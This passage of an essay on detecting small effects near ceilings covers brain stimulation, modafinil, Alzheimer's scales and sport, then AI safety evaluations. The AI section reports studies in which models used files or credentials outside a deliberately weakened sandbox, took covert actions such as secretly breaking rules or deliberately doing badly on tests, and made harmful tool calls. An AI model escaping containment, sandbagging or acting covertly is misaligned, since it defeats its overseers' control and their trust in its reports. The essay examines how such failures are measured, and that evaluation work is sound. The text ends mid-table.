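At the last test, the gap was as large among the musicians as among the non-musicians, but it was not significant among the musicians because their scores varied about twice as much. A rough 95% interval for the musicians' benefit runs from −0.01 to 0.05, which includes both no benefit and more than twice the non-musicians' benefit. The early sessions suggest that stimulation helped the musicians less, but claiming that the groups differ requires testing that difference directly. At eight days, the two gaps differ by 0.001, with an interval of about 0.03 either way, so there may be no difference for a ceiling or anything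 else to explain.

### Recognition and recall in the same people

If a ceiling hides an effect, a harder test of the same people should reveal it. Habich, Klöppel and colleagues (2017) came close to making this comparison in *Anodal tDCS Enhances Verbal Episodic Memory in Initially Low Performers*. They gave 43 healthy young adults real or sham stimulation during the learning of 40 words. Earlier studies had used half or a third as many words, and the researchers lengthened the list to avoid a ceiling. About 20 minutes later, participants recalled as many words as they could, then picked out the learned words from a list of 80.

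Recognition was at ceiling, with 93.7% of answers correct on average, and barely differed between the groups (p = .69). Free recall left room to improve, and the difference between the groups just missed significance (p = .053). That p-value corresponds to a benefit of about 0.6 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 1.2.

The recall result leaves a substantial benefit possible, whereas the recognition result alone might have suggested that stimulation does nothing for memory. Recognition may have been too easy to show a benefit. But chance could also produce this contrast if stimulation did nothing, since the recall result was itself null. Recognition and recall also depend on partly different processes, so stimulation might help people retrieve words without helping them recognise them. A harder recognition test, with distractors similar to the learned words, would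 separate these explanations better than a switch to recall.

### Small samples and uncertain stimulation

Four of the studies above stimulated the brains of skilled people. The two pianist papers and the study of G.M. all explained their results by some kind of limit, but none tested whether the performers had reached it. Only Sánchez-Kuhn and colleagues checked the explanation against evidence of continued improvement, and they rejected it. Four papers can't establish how common untested ceiling explanations are, but they show that a ceiling can easily become the default explanation for a null result in experts.

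Small samples explain the null results at least as well. A study that gives 12 people both real and sham stimulation has 80% power only if the average benefit is about 0.9 standard deviations of the within-person differences between conditions. If the true benefit were 0.3 standard deviations, the chance of a significant result would be about 16%. Sánchez-Kuhn and colleagues compared nine stimulated musicians with ten others, a design that has 80% power only if the benefit is about 1.4 standard deviations. With a true benefit of 0.3, the chance of a significant result is about 10%.

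Brain stimulation is unlikely to produce large benefits even in beginners. Sánchez-Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis which found that stimulation improved motor skill, but with rather small effect sizes. They also cite an experiment with a similar typing task in which, unlike in their own study, the benefit had faded after a week. If stimulation has a small and unreliable effect on people with plenty of room to improve, many null results in experts need no special explanation.

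The studies also did not verify that the current had changed the brain as intended. Magnetic pulses over the motor cortex can measure its excitability before and after stimulation, but Furuya and colleagues did not take this measurement in 2013 and acknowledged that the physiological effect may have been too weak in their pianists. In 2014 they noted that their large electrodes might also have affected neighbouring areas. Without such a measurement, a null result could mean either that the pianists were at their limit or that the stimulation did not take effect.

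The untrained group in the 2014 study served as a partial positive control. Its improvement suggests that the stimulation could work with that equipment and task, so the pianists' different response deserves more weight than the null result of the 2013 study, which had no such group. However, this improvement doesn't show that the current had the same physiological effect in the pianists.

### Why low performers seem to gain most

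Many stimulation studies report that people with low initial scores benefit most. Sánchez-Kuhn and colleagues list examples, including experiments with surgical trainees and jazz musicians. In the jazz study, stimulation helped novice improvisers but did nothing for experienced players or made them worse. Low performers might well have more to gain, but the same pattern can appear when a treatment has no effect on anyone.

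The reason is regression to the mean. Every test score is partly luck, and people with very low scores have had more bad luck than average. When they take the test again, their luck is usually closer to average and their scores rise. People with very high scores tend to fall back for the same reason.

Suppose a large group takes a memory test twice, with an ineffective treatment in between. True ability has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. Luck adds or subtracts a random amount with a standard deviation of 6, independently each time. The recorded scores then have a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 8² + 6²), and true ability accounts for 64% of their variance. People who score ten points below the mean on the first test will, on average, score 6.4 points below it on the second. The table splits the group in half by first score.

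| Half of the group | First test | Second test | Second test if practice adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scorers | 42.0 | 44.9 | 47.9 |
| Upper scorers | 58.0 | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Everyone | 50.0 | 50.0 | 53.0 |

The treatment did nothing and the test had no ceiling, but in the third column the treatment seems to help low performers by 2.9 points and harm high performers by the same amount. In the last column, practice on the test adds three points for everyone, so low performers gain 5.9 points and high performers gain 0.1. These gains look as if the treatment helped only low performers and high performers had reached a ceiling.

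A correlation between first scores and gains has the same flaw. In this example it would be −0.42, and it would be statistically significant in nearly 80% of studies with 40 people. The flaw can also occur in a crossover study, in which each person receives both treatments, if the benefit (real minus sham) is plotted against the sham score. Bad luck in the sham session lowers the sham score and raises the apparent benefit. A ceiling on scores strengthens the pattern, because people at the top score can fall but can't rise.

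A separate sham group solves most of the problem, because regression to the mean affects both groups equally. The relevant comparison is between low performers who received real stimulation and equally low performers who received the sham. The main comparison in the 2014 pianist study avoids the problem differently, because the investigators grouped people by musical training rather than by their first scores.

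Habich and colleagues did have a sham group, and found that the benefit of stimulation depended on how many words from the middle of the list people remembered in the first round (p = .032). The benefit was significant only for those who remembered seven or fewer, about 44% of the sample. Regression to the mean alone doesn't explain this difference between the groups. But people gave their baseline answers after the current had already been running for several minutes. If stimulation affected those answers, the low scorers in the two groups weren't comparable. A score from before the stimulation would have avoided this problem. Even then, the interaction might depend on the scale, like the removable interactions discussed earlier.

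Researchers can also predict the benefit from something other than an earlier score on the same test. In *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) link the benefit of stimulation for mathematical learning to the coordination of activity between brain regions and to signalling by GABA, a chemical that inhibits nerve cells. Luck on a mathematics test doesn't affect a brain scan, so regression to the mean in the test scores would not create such a link.

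## Drugs, cognitive tests and elite sport

Doctors prescribe modafinil to keep people with sleep disorders awake, and some healthy people take it in the hope of thinking better. As with brain stimulation, if healthy people seem to gain little from it, the test may have been too easy or the treatment may have done little.

### Modafinil on simple and complex tests

*Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (Battleday and Brem, 2015) reviewed 24 studies of the drug in rested, healthy adults. Most studies that used simple tests found better executive function, which includes planning and switching between tasks. Only half found better attention, learning or memory. Studies that used more complex tests consistently found better attention, executive function and learning.

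The reviewers think ceilings explain much of the difference. In passages Thompson (2015) quotes on his blog, they note that many of the simple tests came from clinics. One asks people to draw the hands of a clock at a given time, which can reveal dementia but hardly distinguishes between healthy students. Several studies also found ceilings on tests of pattern recognition and spatial working memory. In PsyPost's *Modafinil* (2015), Battleday and Brem write that the drug's benefits "appeared much stronger" once they took this into account.

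They also note that several studies found significant benefits after restricting the analysis to people with low baseline scores, and that the same simple tests show robust effects in sleep-deprived people. A test ceiling could explain both findings, but so could a drug that only helps people who are below their best, for example by restoring the alertness a tired person has lost.

A ceiling doesn't always hide an effect. Battleday and Brem report ceilings on the tests of pattern recognition memory and spatial working memory in a 2003 trial by Turner and colleagues. *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* reports that the trial still found a significant improvement in visual recognition memory, but not in spatial working memory.

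The contrast between simple and complex tests is also based on counting which studies found an effect. Most of the studies were small, and the average was about 30 participants. If a drug improves scores by 0.12 standard deviations, a study that tests 30 people with and without it will find a significant benefit only about 13% of the time, assuming each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.7. Low statistical power could therefore explain the null results on simple tests without a ceiling effect. The consistent benefits on complex tests are harder to explain if the true effect is that small. Battleday and Brem considered whether longer tests had given experimenters more chances to influence participants, but found no clear sign of it.

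Later reviews pooled effect sizes. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) combined 19 trials and found an overall benefit of 0.10 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.15), with no significant difference between types of mental ability. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), Roberts, Jones and colleagues found a benefit of 0.12 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.21) across 14 studies. Where a study reported several levels of difficulty, they used the hardest, which should have reduced any ceiling effect. They couldn't obtain usable data from 22 other papers, many of which reported null effects, so the true average may be lower.

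The estimate from Roberts and colleagues narrowly passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2, but that test applies to recorded scores. In the earlier calculation for a hard ceiling, a true effect of 0.2 shrank to a recorded effect of 0.124 when 80% of the untreated group had the top mark. Even if 80% of people on placebo had scored perfectly on every test, the pooled result would imply a true benefit of only about 0.2, or about 0.35 at the upper end of the interval.

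Their results for another stimulant, methylphenidate (Ritalin), provide a rough positive control. The drug improved recall by 0.43 standard deviations, while modafinil's effect was 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.19). The trials differed, but some recall tests are evidently hard enough to show a drug benefit.

A hard task doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave people the knapsack problem, in which they choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Participants found the best solution only about half the time, so they had plenty of room to improve. Modafinil, methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine all made them work longer and try more moves, but the value of their solutions fell.

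Some of the simple tests therefore do have ceilings, but the difference in results between simple and complex tests is weak evidence that these ceilings hid a substantial benefit. A trial that gave the same people easy and hard versions of one task, with and without the drug, would provide much stronger evidence.

### Alzheimer's patients for whom the test is too easy

The case for an instrument ceiling is stronger in trials of Alzheimer's drugs. For decades, the usual measure has been the Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale–Cognitive subscale (ADAS-Cog). Its standard version has 11 parts, including recalling words, naming objects and following commands. Errors add points, so scores range from 0 (best) to 70 (worst).

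The scale was designed for people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Drug developers now also want to treat people with mild cognitive impairment, who have measurable memory problems but manage daily life largely on their own. Podhorna, Krahnke and colleagues (2016), in *Alzheimer’s Disease Assessment Scale–Cognitive subscale variants in mild cognitive impairment*, cite earlier work showing that these people tend to get the best possible score on eight of the scale's 11 parts.

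In their own data, the 382 people with mild cognitive impairment averaged 9.5 error points out of 70. Three memory tests accounted for 8.2 of those points. The other eight parts, which allow up to 40 error points, contributed about 1.3, so the average person was within about 3% of a perfect score on them.

Most of the new drugs aim to slow a decline. If a test's ceiling hides that decline, a drug that prevented it would appear to have no effect.

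Podhorna and colleagues compared four versions of the scale. The three-item version keeps only the memory tests that are less prone to ceilings. The five-item version adds two tasks that are harder for people in the early stages, delayed word recall and crossing out digits. The 13-item version adds the same two tasks to the full scale. The table gives the approximate number of people needed per group for 80% power to detect a drug that halves the average decline, calculated by applying the earlier sample-size formula to the study's unadjusted two-year changes.

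| Version | Everyone with mild cognitive impairment | Only those with biological signs of Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| 11 items (standard) | 1,500 | 420 |
| 3 items | 1,600 | 410 |
| 5 items | 1,200 | 350 |
| 13 items | 1,100 | 350 |

Removing the easy items does not reduce the required sample, because items on which nearly everyone scores zero add little noise to the total. Adding harder tasks reduces it by about a quarter. Choosing patients by the levels of two proteins in their spinal fluid reduces it by around 70%. However, only 54% of the group qualified, so a trial would have to screen nearly twice as many people as it enrolled.

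Selecting people with these signs helps so much because those without them didn't get worse over two years, so a drug would have no decline to slow. Making the test easier or harder would not change this. Podhorna and colleagues describe the benefit of selection as subtle, since even the selected group worsened by only 1.9 points on the standard scale.

People with mild Alzheimer's disease decline faster. Over one year, the same calculation gives about 115 people per group with the 13-item version, 175 with the five-item version and 290 with the three-item version. The eight easy parts account for about 1.7 of the 4.4 points of decline on the 13-item version, because these patients have begun to make mistakes on them. After adjusting for age and other characteristics, Podhorna and colleagues found that the five- and 13-item versions were the most sensitive, but the uncertainty was large.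 They concluded that at this stage adding items is more useful than removing them, and that neither makes a compelling difference in mild cognitive impairment.

Harrison (2025), a co-author of that study, is more negative in *Capturing cognitive efficacy in Alzheimer's disease clinical trials*. He writes that adding items hasn't fixed the scale, yet it remains the preferred measure. *New scoring methodology improves the sensitivity of the Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale-Cognitive* instead proposes extracting more information from the existing items. The paper also mentions a suggestion that low sensitivity may explain why every Alzheimer's drug trial to date has failed. That is too strong, since regulators had already approved some drugs, and an ineffective drug will fail on any test.

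Newer composite measures combine tests from several sources. *Cognition comes of age* describes one, Catch-Cog, which combines the memory parts of the ADAS-Cog with tests of executive function. It leaves out the easiest parts of the ADAS-Cog and covers abilities that the original scale misses. But Bellio, Oxtoby and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing large Alzheimer's disease cognitive datasets*, warn that insensitive components can weaken a composite and that existing composites have had limited validation. They suggest timed tests, tests with no maximum score and adaptive tests, which adjust their difficulty to the person.

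### Small gains in elite sport

Timed sports have no maximum score, but intervention effects are still hard to detect in elite athletes. These athletes have little improvement left to make, and the remaining gains are small compared with the ordinary variation in their performances.

The sports scientist Will Hopkins proposed that the smallest worthwhile change in performance is about 0.3 times the variation in one athlete's results between competitions, expressed as a percentage of the average. According to *Monitoring training status with HR measures*, simulations suggest that a top athlete who improves by this much may win one extra medal in every ten races.

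Two equally good rivals each win half their races against each other. If one improves by 0.3 times the race-to-race variation, she wins only about 58% of them, because she still often loses when she has a bad day or her rival has a good one.

The smallest worthwhile change differs between sports. *Effect of 10 Week Beta-Alanine Supplementation on Competition and Training Performance* gives a race-to-race standard deviation of 0.8% for elite swimmers and a smallest worthwhile change of 0.3%. *Meta-analyses of the effects of high-intensity interval training in elite athletes* uses 0.3 to 0.5% for runners and 1% of average power for cyclists, rowers and kayakers.

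Suppose a swimmer covers 400 metres in four minutes, and a new training method makes her 0.5% faster, or 1.2 seconds. She would now win about 67% of races against a previously equal rival. But if her times vary by 0.8% from one swim to the next, the typical error of a single time trial is 1.9 seconds, which is larger than the gain. The difference between one trial before the training and one after has a standard deviation of 2.7 seconds. In about a third of such comparisons, she would be slower in the second trial even though the training had worked.

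A study that timed each swimmer once with the new method and once without would need about 40 swimmers to detect the gain with 80% power, and that many swimmers of that standard may not be available. About 12 would be enough if each swam four trials under each condition. This assumes that the method helps everyone equally, that its effects don't carry over and that the errors are independent. The last assumption fails if a swimmer has a cold throughout one set of trials. A more reliable test would also reduce the number of trials needed, to a quarter if it halved the random variation.

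*Integrative Field-Based Health and Performance Research* gives a more extreme example. After more than 86 hours of racing in the 2011 Tour de France, the rider in tenth place was about ten minutes, or 0.19%, behind the winner. According to the paper, detecting a difference this small would require thousands of athletes. That is plausible when comparing two separate groups whose members differ by a few per cent, but a study that tested the same athletes repeatedly would need far fewer.

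Some studies are too small for a significance test to be useful. *Collective case study on periodized training in elite female middle- and long-distance* followed five elite swimmers. A standard rank test on five people can't give a two-sided p-value below .06, however much all five improve. The investigators instead reported each swimmer's change, with confidence intervals where possible, and compared the changes with normal variation between competitions.

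### The dispute over magnitude-based inference

In 2006, Hopkins and Alan Batterham introduced magnitude-based inference as an alternative to significance tests. An analyst first sets a range of trivial effects, using the smallest worthwhile change or a default of 0.2 standard deviations either way. A spreadsheet then calculates the chances that the true effect is beneficial, trivial or harmful. In the usual version, the analyst calls the result "unclear" if the chances of benefit and harm are both above 5%. Otherwise the analyst labels it with a term such as "possibly" for a 25 to 75% chance of benefit or "likely" for 75 to 95%.

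Suppose a study of swimmers finds a gain of 0.6% with a standard error of 0.4%. An ordinary test gives p = .13, which is not significant. With a smallest worthwhile change of 0.3%, magnitude-based inference gives a 77% chance of benefit and a 1% chance of harm, so the intervention is rated "likely beneficial".

Statisticians object that the calculation behind these percentages treats the p-value for a hypothesis as the probability that the hypothesis is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the benefit is no larger than 0.3%, and the p-value is .23. Treating it this way is valid only if every possible effect was equally plausible before the study, including a record-breaking gain of 5%. Someone who expected about two-thirds of such methods to change times by less than 0.3% either way would put the chance of a worthwhile benefit at about 36% after seeing the same data. *Bayesian Estimation of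 Small Effects in Exercise and Sports Science* explores a Bayesian approach, which would make such assumptions explicit.

Lohse, Sainani and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic review of the use of "magnitude-based inference" in sports science*, examined 232 studies that used the method. The studies with more than one group had a median of ten people per group, and only 15% of all the studies reported planning their sample size. They also calculated how often the method would report an effect, in either direction, when there was none. The figures below are for two groups tested before and after an intervention.

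| Situation | At least "possible" | At least "likely" | p < .05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people per group, default settings | 35% | 16% | 5% |
| 20 people per group, default settings | 52% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 people per group, maximum chance of harm 0.5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 10 people per group, at least one false result in ten independent tests | 99% | 82% | 40% |

A larger sample can make a false "possible" result more common because fewer results count as unclear. The stricter limit on harm almost solves the problem, but only 8% of the studies used it. The typical study ran 30 tests related to its main hypotheses, so some apparent effects were almost inevitable. One team reported that an intervention "almost certainly" improved jumping, although Lohse and colleagues calculated an ordinary p-value of .13.

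Defenders reply that small samples are unavoidable with elite athletes, and that researchers should publish what they can learn from them. Some count a result as an error only if it claims a benefit when the true effect is harmful, and argue that calling an effect "possible" or "likely", as in the usual version of the method, is not a false claim. *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* concedes that the method may increase errors and introduce investigator bias, but sees an advantage in requiring researchers to define an important effect in advance.

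Lohse and colleagues agree that sport may sometimes justify accepting more false positives than medicine does. A coach might reasonably try a cheap, harmless change on weak evidence. But in 81% of the studies, the investigators treated "possible" or "likely" as enough to claim an effect, and none required "very likely". Most also used the default threshold of 0.2 standard deviations, which suggests they hadn't thought much about how large an effect mattered in their sport. The defence therefore applies to careful use of the method, not to how most researchers used it. *Recommendations for the design of randomized controlled trials in strength and conditioning* advises against using the method at all, because it reduces false negatives at the cost of many more false positives.

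A confidence interval already provides most of what a coach needs. In the swimming example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.2% to a gain of 1.4%, so it includes both no benefit and a benefit worth several medals. A sample of 12 swimmers provides less information than a sample of 40, however the result is labelled.

### Which remedy suits which case

A harder test helps when people can do better than the scale can show, and a more reliable test helps when random variation obscures a change that the scale does record. A larger sample helps in both situations if the scores reflect at least some of the effect, but it may be too expensive or impossible to recruit. Detecting a modafinil benefit of 0.12 standard deviations would take about 1,100 people per group or, under the same assumption as before, about 330 people tested both with and without the drug.

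| Case | Harder test | More reliable test | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil in rested, healthy adults | Useful where most people get nearly everything right, though unlikely to reveal a large benefit | Useful, because the average effect is small | Useful, especially if each person takes both drug and placebo |
| Drugs for early Alzheimer's disease | Useful, particularly with delayed recall and tests of executive function | Useful, because yearly changes are small compared with their variation | Useful, but selecting patients who are likely to decline saves more |
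| Training methods for elite athletes | No use, because times and distances have no maximum score | The best remedy, including repeated trials for each athlete | Useful in principle, but there are few elite athletes |

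## Testing safety interventions on AI models that rarely misbehave

Safety researchers face the same problem when a model's failure rate is close to zero. By the 47/p rule, detecting an intervention that halves a 0.2% failure rate takes about 23,500 trials per group, and many safety tests have only a few hundred prompts. But a model that almost never fails one safety test may often fail another, so the number of trials needed depends heavily on the test.

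### Failure rates in developers' 2026 reports

Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 gave harmless responses 98.76% and 99.78% of the time on Anthropic's standard test using requests that violate its usage policy. Anthropic introduced harder tests with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because the older ones "were nearing saturation".

Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, gave harmless responses 97.84% of the time, 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the model's system card. The failure rate therefore nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Anthropic had also added a category for illegal and controlled substances to the test, so part of the gap may reflect the new questions. Still, a nearly saturated test can reveal that a model has become less safe, because the score has far more room to fall than to rise.

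An overall score can also hide a weak category. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower harmless-response rate than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. If such requests made up 5% of the test and a model failed 10% of them, they would add only 0.5 percentage points to its overall failure rate.

Tests of models acting as agents leave more room for improvement. When Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 security tasks without the safeguards it uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also ran a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment), with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials outside the sandbox. The last column applies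 the earlier sample-size formula to each rate.

| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Trials per group to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 80 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 185 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 880 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 1,400 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 1,500 |

The drop from 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but the two models differ in many ways, and we can't tell from the drop which change caused it. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be chance. If the scenarios are independent, the test is still large enough to detect one more halving of the rate. Detecting the halving after that would take about 3,000 trials per group.

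### Studies that started with few failures

Many AI models can call tools, which are software functions for actions such as searching records or rejecting a job applicant. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce harmful tool calls by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. They estimated a direction in those activations associated with harmful calls and added a vector pointing the opposite way.

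To choose a steering strength, they tested several on 17 scenarios, each in five languages with four responses per language. They looked for the strength that most reduced tool calls that could change something, provided that the model could still use tools properly. Two of the six models, both from the Qwen family, made no such calls in 340 responses without steering. No strength could reduce the number further, so the procedure selected no intervention for these models.

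The final test used 40 other scenarios and 800 responses per model. One Qwen model made harmful calls in 19 responses (2.38%) and the other in eight (1.00%). The paper lists the effect of steering on both as 0.00 points, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.00. Bonás and colleagues explain that they reused the baseline responses to get these figures. The zero-width interval therefore doesn't show that steering has no effect, since they never tested whether it could have prevented those 27 failures.

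The 340 clean responses were weaker evidence than their number suggests. If they had been independent draws from the same kind of scenario as the final test, a model with a failure rate of 2.38% would have had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of producing no failures. More likely, a few scenarios caused most of the failures, and none of them was among the 17. In another set of 2,560 responses, the smaller Qwen model failed only twice, both times on closely related requests.

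Steering clearly reduced harmful calls in models that made more of them. The rate fell from 48.4% to 13.0% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 18.6% to 10.9% in Ministral-3-14B. Steering may work equally well in the Qwen models, but they made almost no harmful calls without it.

In the same study, a change for the worse was much easier to detect. When Bonás and colleagues reversed the direction, harmful calls in the smaller Qwen model rose from none in 800 responses to 609 in 796. This result is partly a positive control, since it shows that the direction affects harmful calls in that model. It doesn't show that pushing the other way would remove the last 2% of failures, which may have a different cause.

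*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, began with much higher rates of misbehavior. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

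About 70 independent trials per group would be enough to detect the drop in o3, but detecting a further halving, from 0.4% to 0.2%, would take about 12,000 per group. A successful intervention therefore makes the next one much harder to evaluate on the same test.

Small counts can also leave it unclear whether a change makes a model's responses less safe. In *PresenceBench*, Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) gave four chat models information about a user's current state, such as how much complexity the person could handle, along with instructions for adapting to it. The researchers wanted to know whether these instructions, which were not a safety intervention, made responses less safe. For example, a model might soften urgent medical advice for a user described as tired.

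Human raters found serious safety failures in six of 72 responses with the instructions and one of 72 without any added information. The difference was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7 (p = .116). The instructions could have had no effect, or they could have caused failures in about one in seven responses. With one failure in the comparison group, the difference would have been significant only if the group with the instructions had at least eight.

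If the true failure rates matched the observed ones, about 150 responses per group would give 80% power. But a difference that attracts attention in a small study is often an overestimate. If the instructions only doubled the failure rate from 1.4% to 2.8%, detecting the increase would take about 1,700 responses per group. The study could not have detected a reduction, because zero failures in one group would not differ significantly from one failure in the other.

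Researchers can often estimate the largest possible effect of an intervention before they run a study. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, examined routers, which send each request to whichever of several models should handle it most safely. They used AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. They calculated that a perfect router would reduce harm on this test by at most two percentage points if it had to choose a model before the attack arrived. A study of an imperfect router on AgentDojo would need to be large enough to detect a smaller reduction.

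### What a run with no failures shows

If a model's failure rate is p, the chance that it has no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. A model with no failures in 1,000 trials therefore has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate, and one with no failures in 520 trials has a bound of about 0.57%.

The upper bound on the failure rate depends heavily on whether the responses are independent. When Bonás and colleagues added an instruction to refuse unethical requests, both Qwen models had no failures in 800 responses, which gives an upper bound of 0.37% if they are all independent. But the 800 responses came from 40 scenarios in 19 groups of related requests. If all the requests in a group succeed or fail together, which is the worst case, the effective sample size is 19 and the bound is about 15%.

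An upper bound doesn't show whether an intervention has improved a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a failure rate of 0.1%, and the new model passes all 520 prompts in a test:

- If the rate is still 0.1%, the chance of a clean result is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%.
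- If it is now 0.05%, the chance is 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77%.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would now give the higher rate a probability of 44%, down from 50%.

The clean result hardly helps distinguish the two rates, because both would usually produce one. Clean results are more informative when failure rates are higher. If the rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. The approximate number of prompts needed is ln(k) / [p(1 − r)], where k is the desired shift in the odds, p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate divided by the higher one. The table gives Kaur's results for a halving of the failure rate.

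| Higher failure rate | Twofold shift | Tenfold shift | Hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The required shift in the odds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. That regulator needs a hundredfold shift, which is practical at a failure rate of 1% but difficult at 0.01%.

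The choice of rates to compare matters as much as the number of prompts. The 520 clean results barely distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, but they favour 0.05% over 1% by more than 140 to one. A clean test can therefore give good evidence that a model doesn't fail often, but almost no evidence about whether an intervention has halved an already small failure rate.

Comparing two models directly is harder still. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes 4,670 prompts per group, in line with the 47/p rule. The tenfold shift needs only 458 prompts because that figure is based on the assumption that the model passes all of them. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would do so only about 10% of the time.

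Kaur found that, at a rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both results favour the lower rate, by about 14 to one for the clean run and seven to one for the run with one failure, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a failure matters less than its absence.

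These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the prompts resemble the situations of interest. With Kaur's example figures of 25 prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur also compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that they differed considerably. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks.

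Unclear reporting can make even a simple count hard to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four bad results among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted prompts instead of responses. As a result, the card doesn't give the failure rate per response, which is the rate a user would experience.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, but its main results follow from elementary probability and are easy to check. Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new, and traces the zero-failure bound to a 1983 paper. The conclusions about particular benchmarks are less certain, because Kaur assumed the models' failure rates instead of measuring them.

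### When the grader makes mistakes

Large safety tests usually rely on another AI model to decide which responses are failures. A small rate of false alarms can overwhelm a rare behaviour. Suppose an intervention halves the true failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of safe responses. With 23,500 trials per group, the expected counts are:

| Group | Real failures | False alarms | Total flagged |
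|---|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | 47 | 235 | 282 |
| With the intervention | 24 | 235 | 258 |

The intervention halved the real failures but reduced flagged responses by only 8%, from about 1.20% to 1.10% of all responses. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 180,000 trials per group, compared with 23,500 if only real failures were flagged.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. Its reported false-positive rate is 1%, and it finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags. Anthropic uses the system to monitor real conversations, where a person can investigate a flag, so this error rate may be acceptable there.

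Missed failures weaken a comparison less than false alarms do. With a grader that caught only 78% of failures but raised no false alarms, the comparison would need about 30,000 trials per group instead of 23,500. If the grader also had a 1% false-alarm rate, the comparison would need about 290,000.

The remedy that takes the least work is to have people check the flagged responses without knowing which group each came from. In the example, they would read about 540 responses instead of 47,000. If they removed every false alarm, the original 23,500 trials per group would again be enough. They would not see failures the grader had missed, so it would also make sense to check a random sample of the unflagged responses.

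More trials don't help if the grader's error rates differ between the two groups. An intervention might lead the model to explain why a request is dangerous, and the grader might mistake some of those explanations for harmful advice. If false alarms rose from 1.0% to 1.2% while the true failure rate fell by 0.1 percentage points, the recorded failure rate would rise by about 0.1 points.

Graders can disagree widely. Bonás and colleagues had two other AI models judge 952 of Llama-3.1-70B's tool calls, and the two judges disagreed on 59% of them. No human had checked the labels. Every judge found that steering reduced harmful calls, but the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. Disagreement that large could easily reverse the apparent direction of a one-point effect.

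The scoring rule can also reward the wrong behaviour. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports on recommendations Anthropic published in November 2026. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals but would fail a user who needed help. Anthropic advises developers to check AI graders against human experts and to measure how often models reject harmless requests.

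### Safe, incapable or aware of the test

Even an accurate failure rate near zero can have several explanations. The model may be safe, it may be unable to do the harmful thing, or it may behave well because it recognises the test.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separated safety from incapacity in agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments at which the next action could do harm. In one, a user has asked for a song and the screen demands a paid subscription. The agent can stop and ask (safe), subscribe without permission (unsafe) or do something irrelevant, such as tapping elsewhere. Three of the eight agents show why the last category matters:

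| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Harmless overall | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
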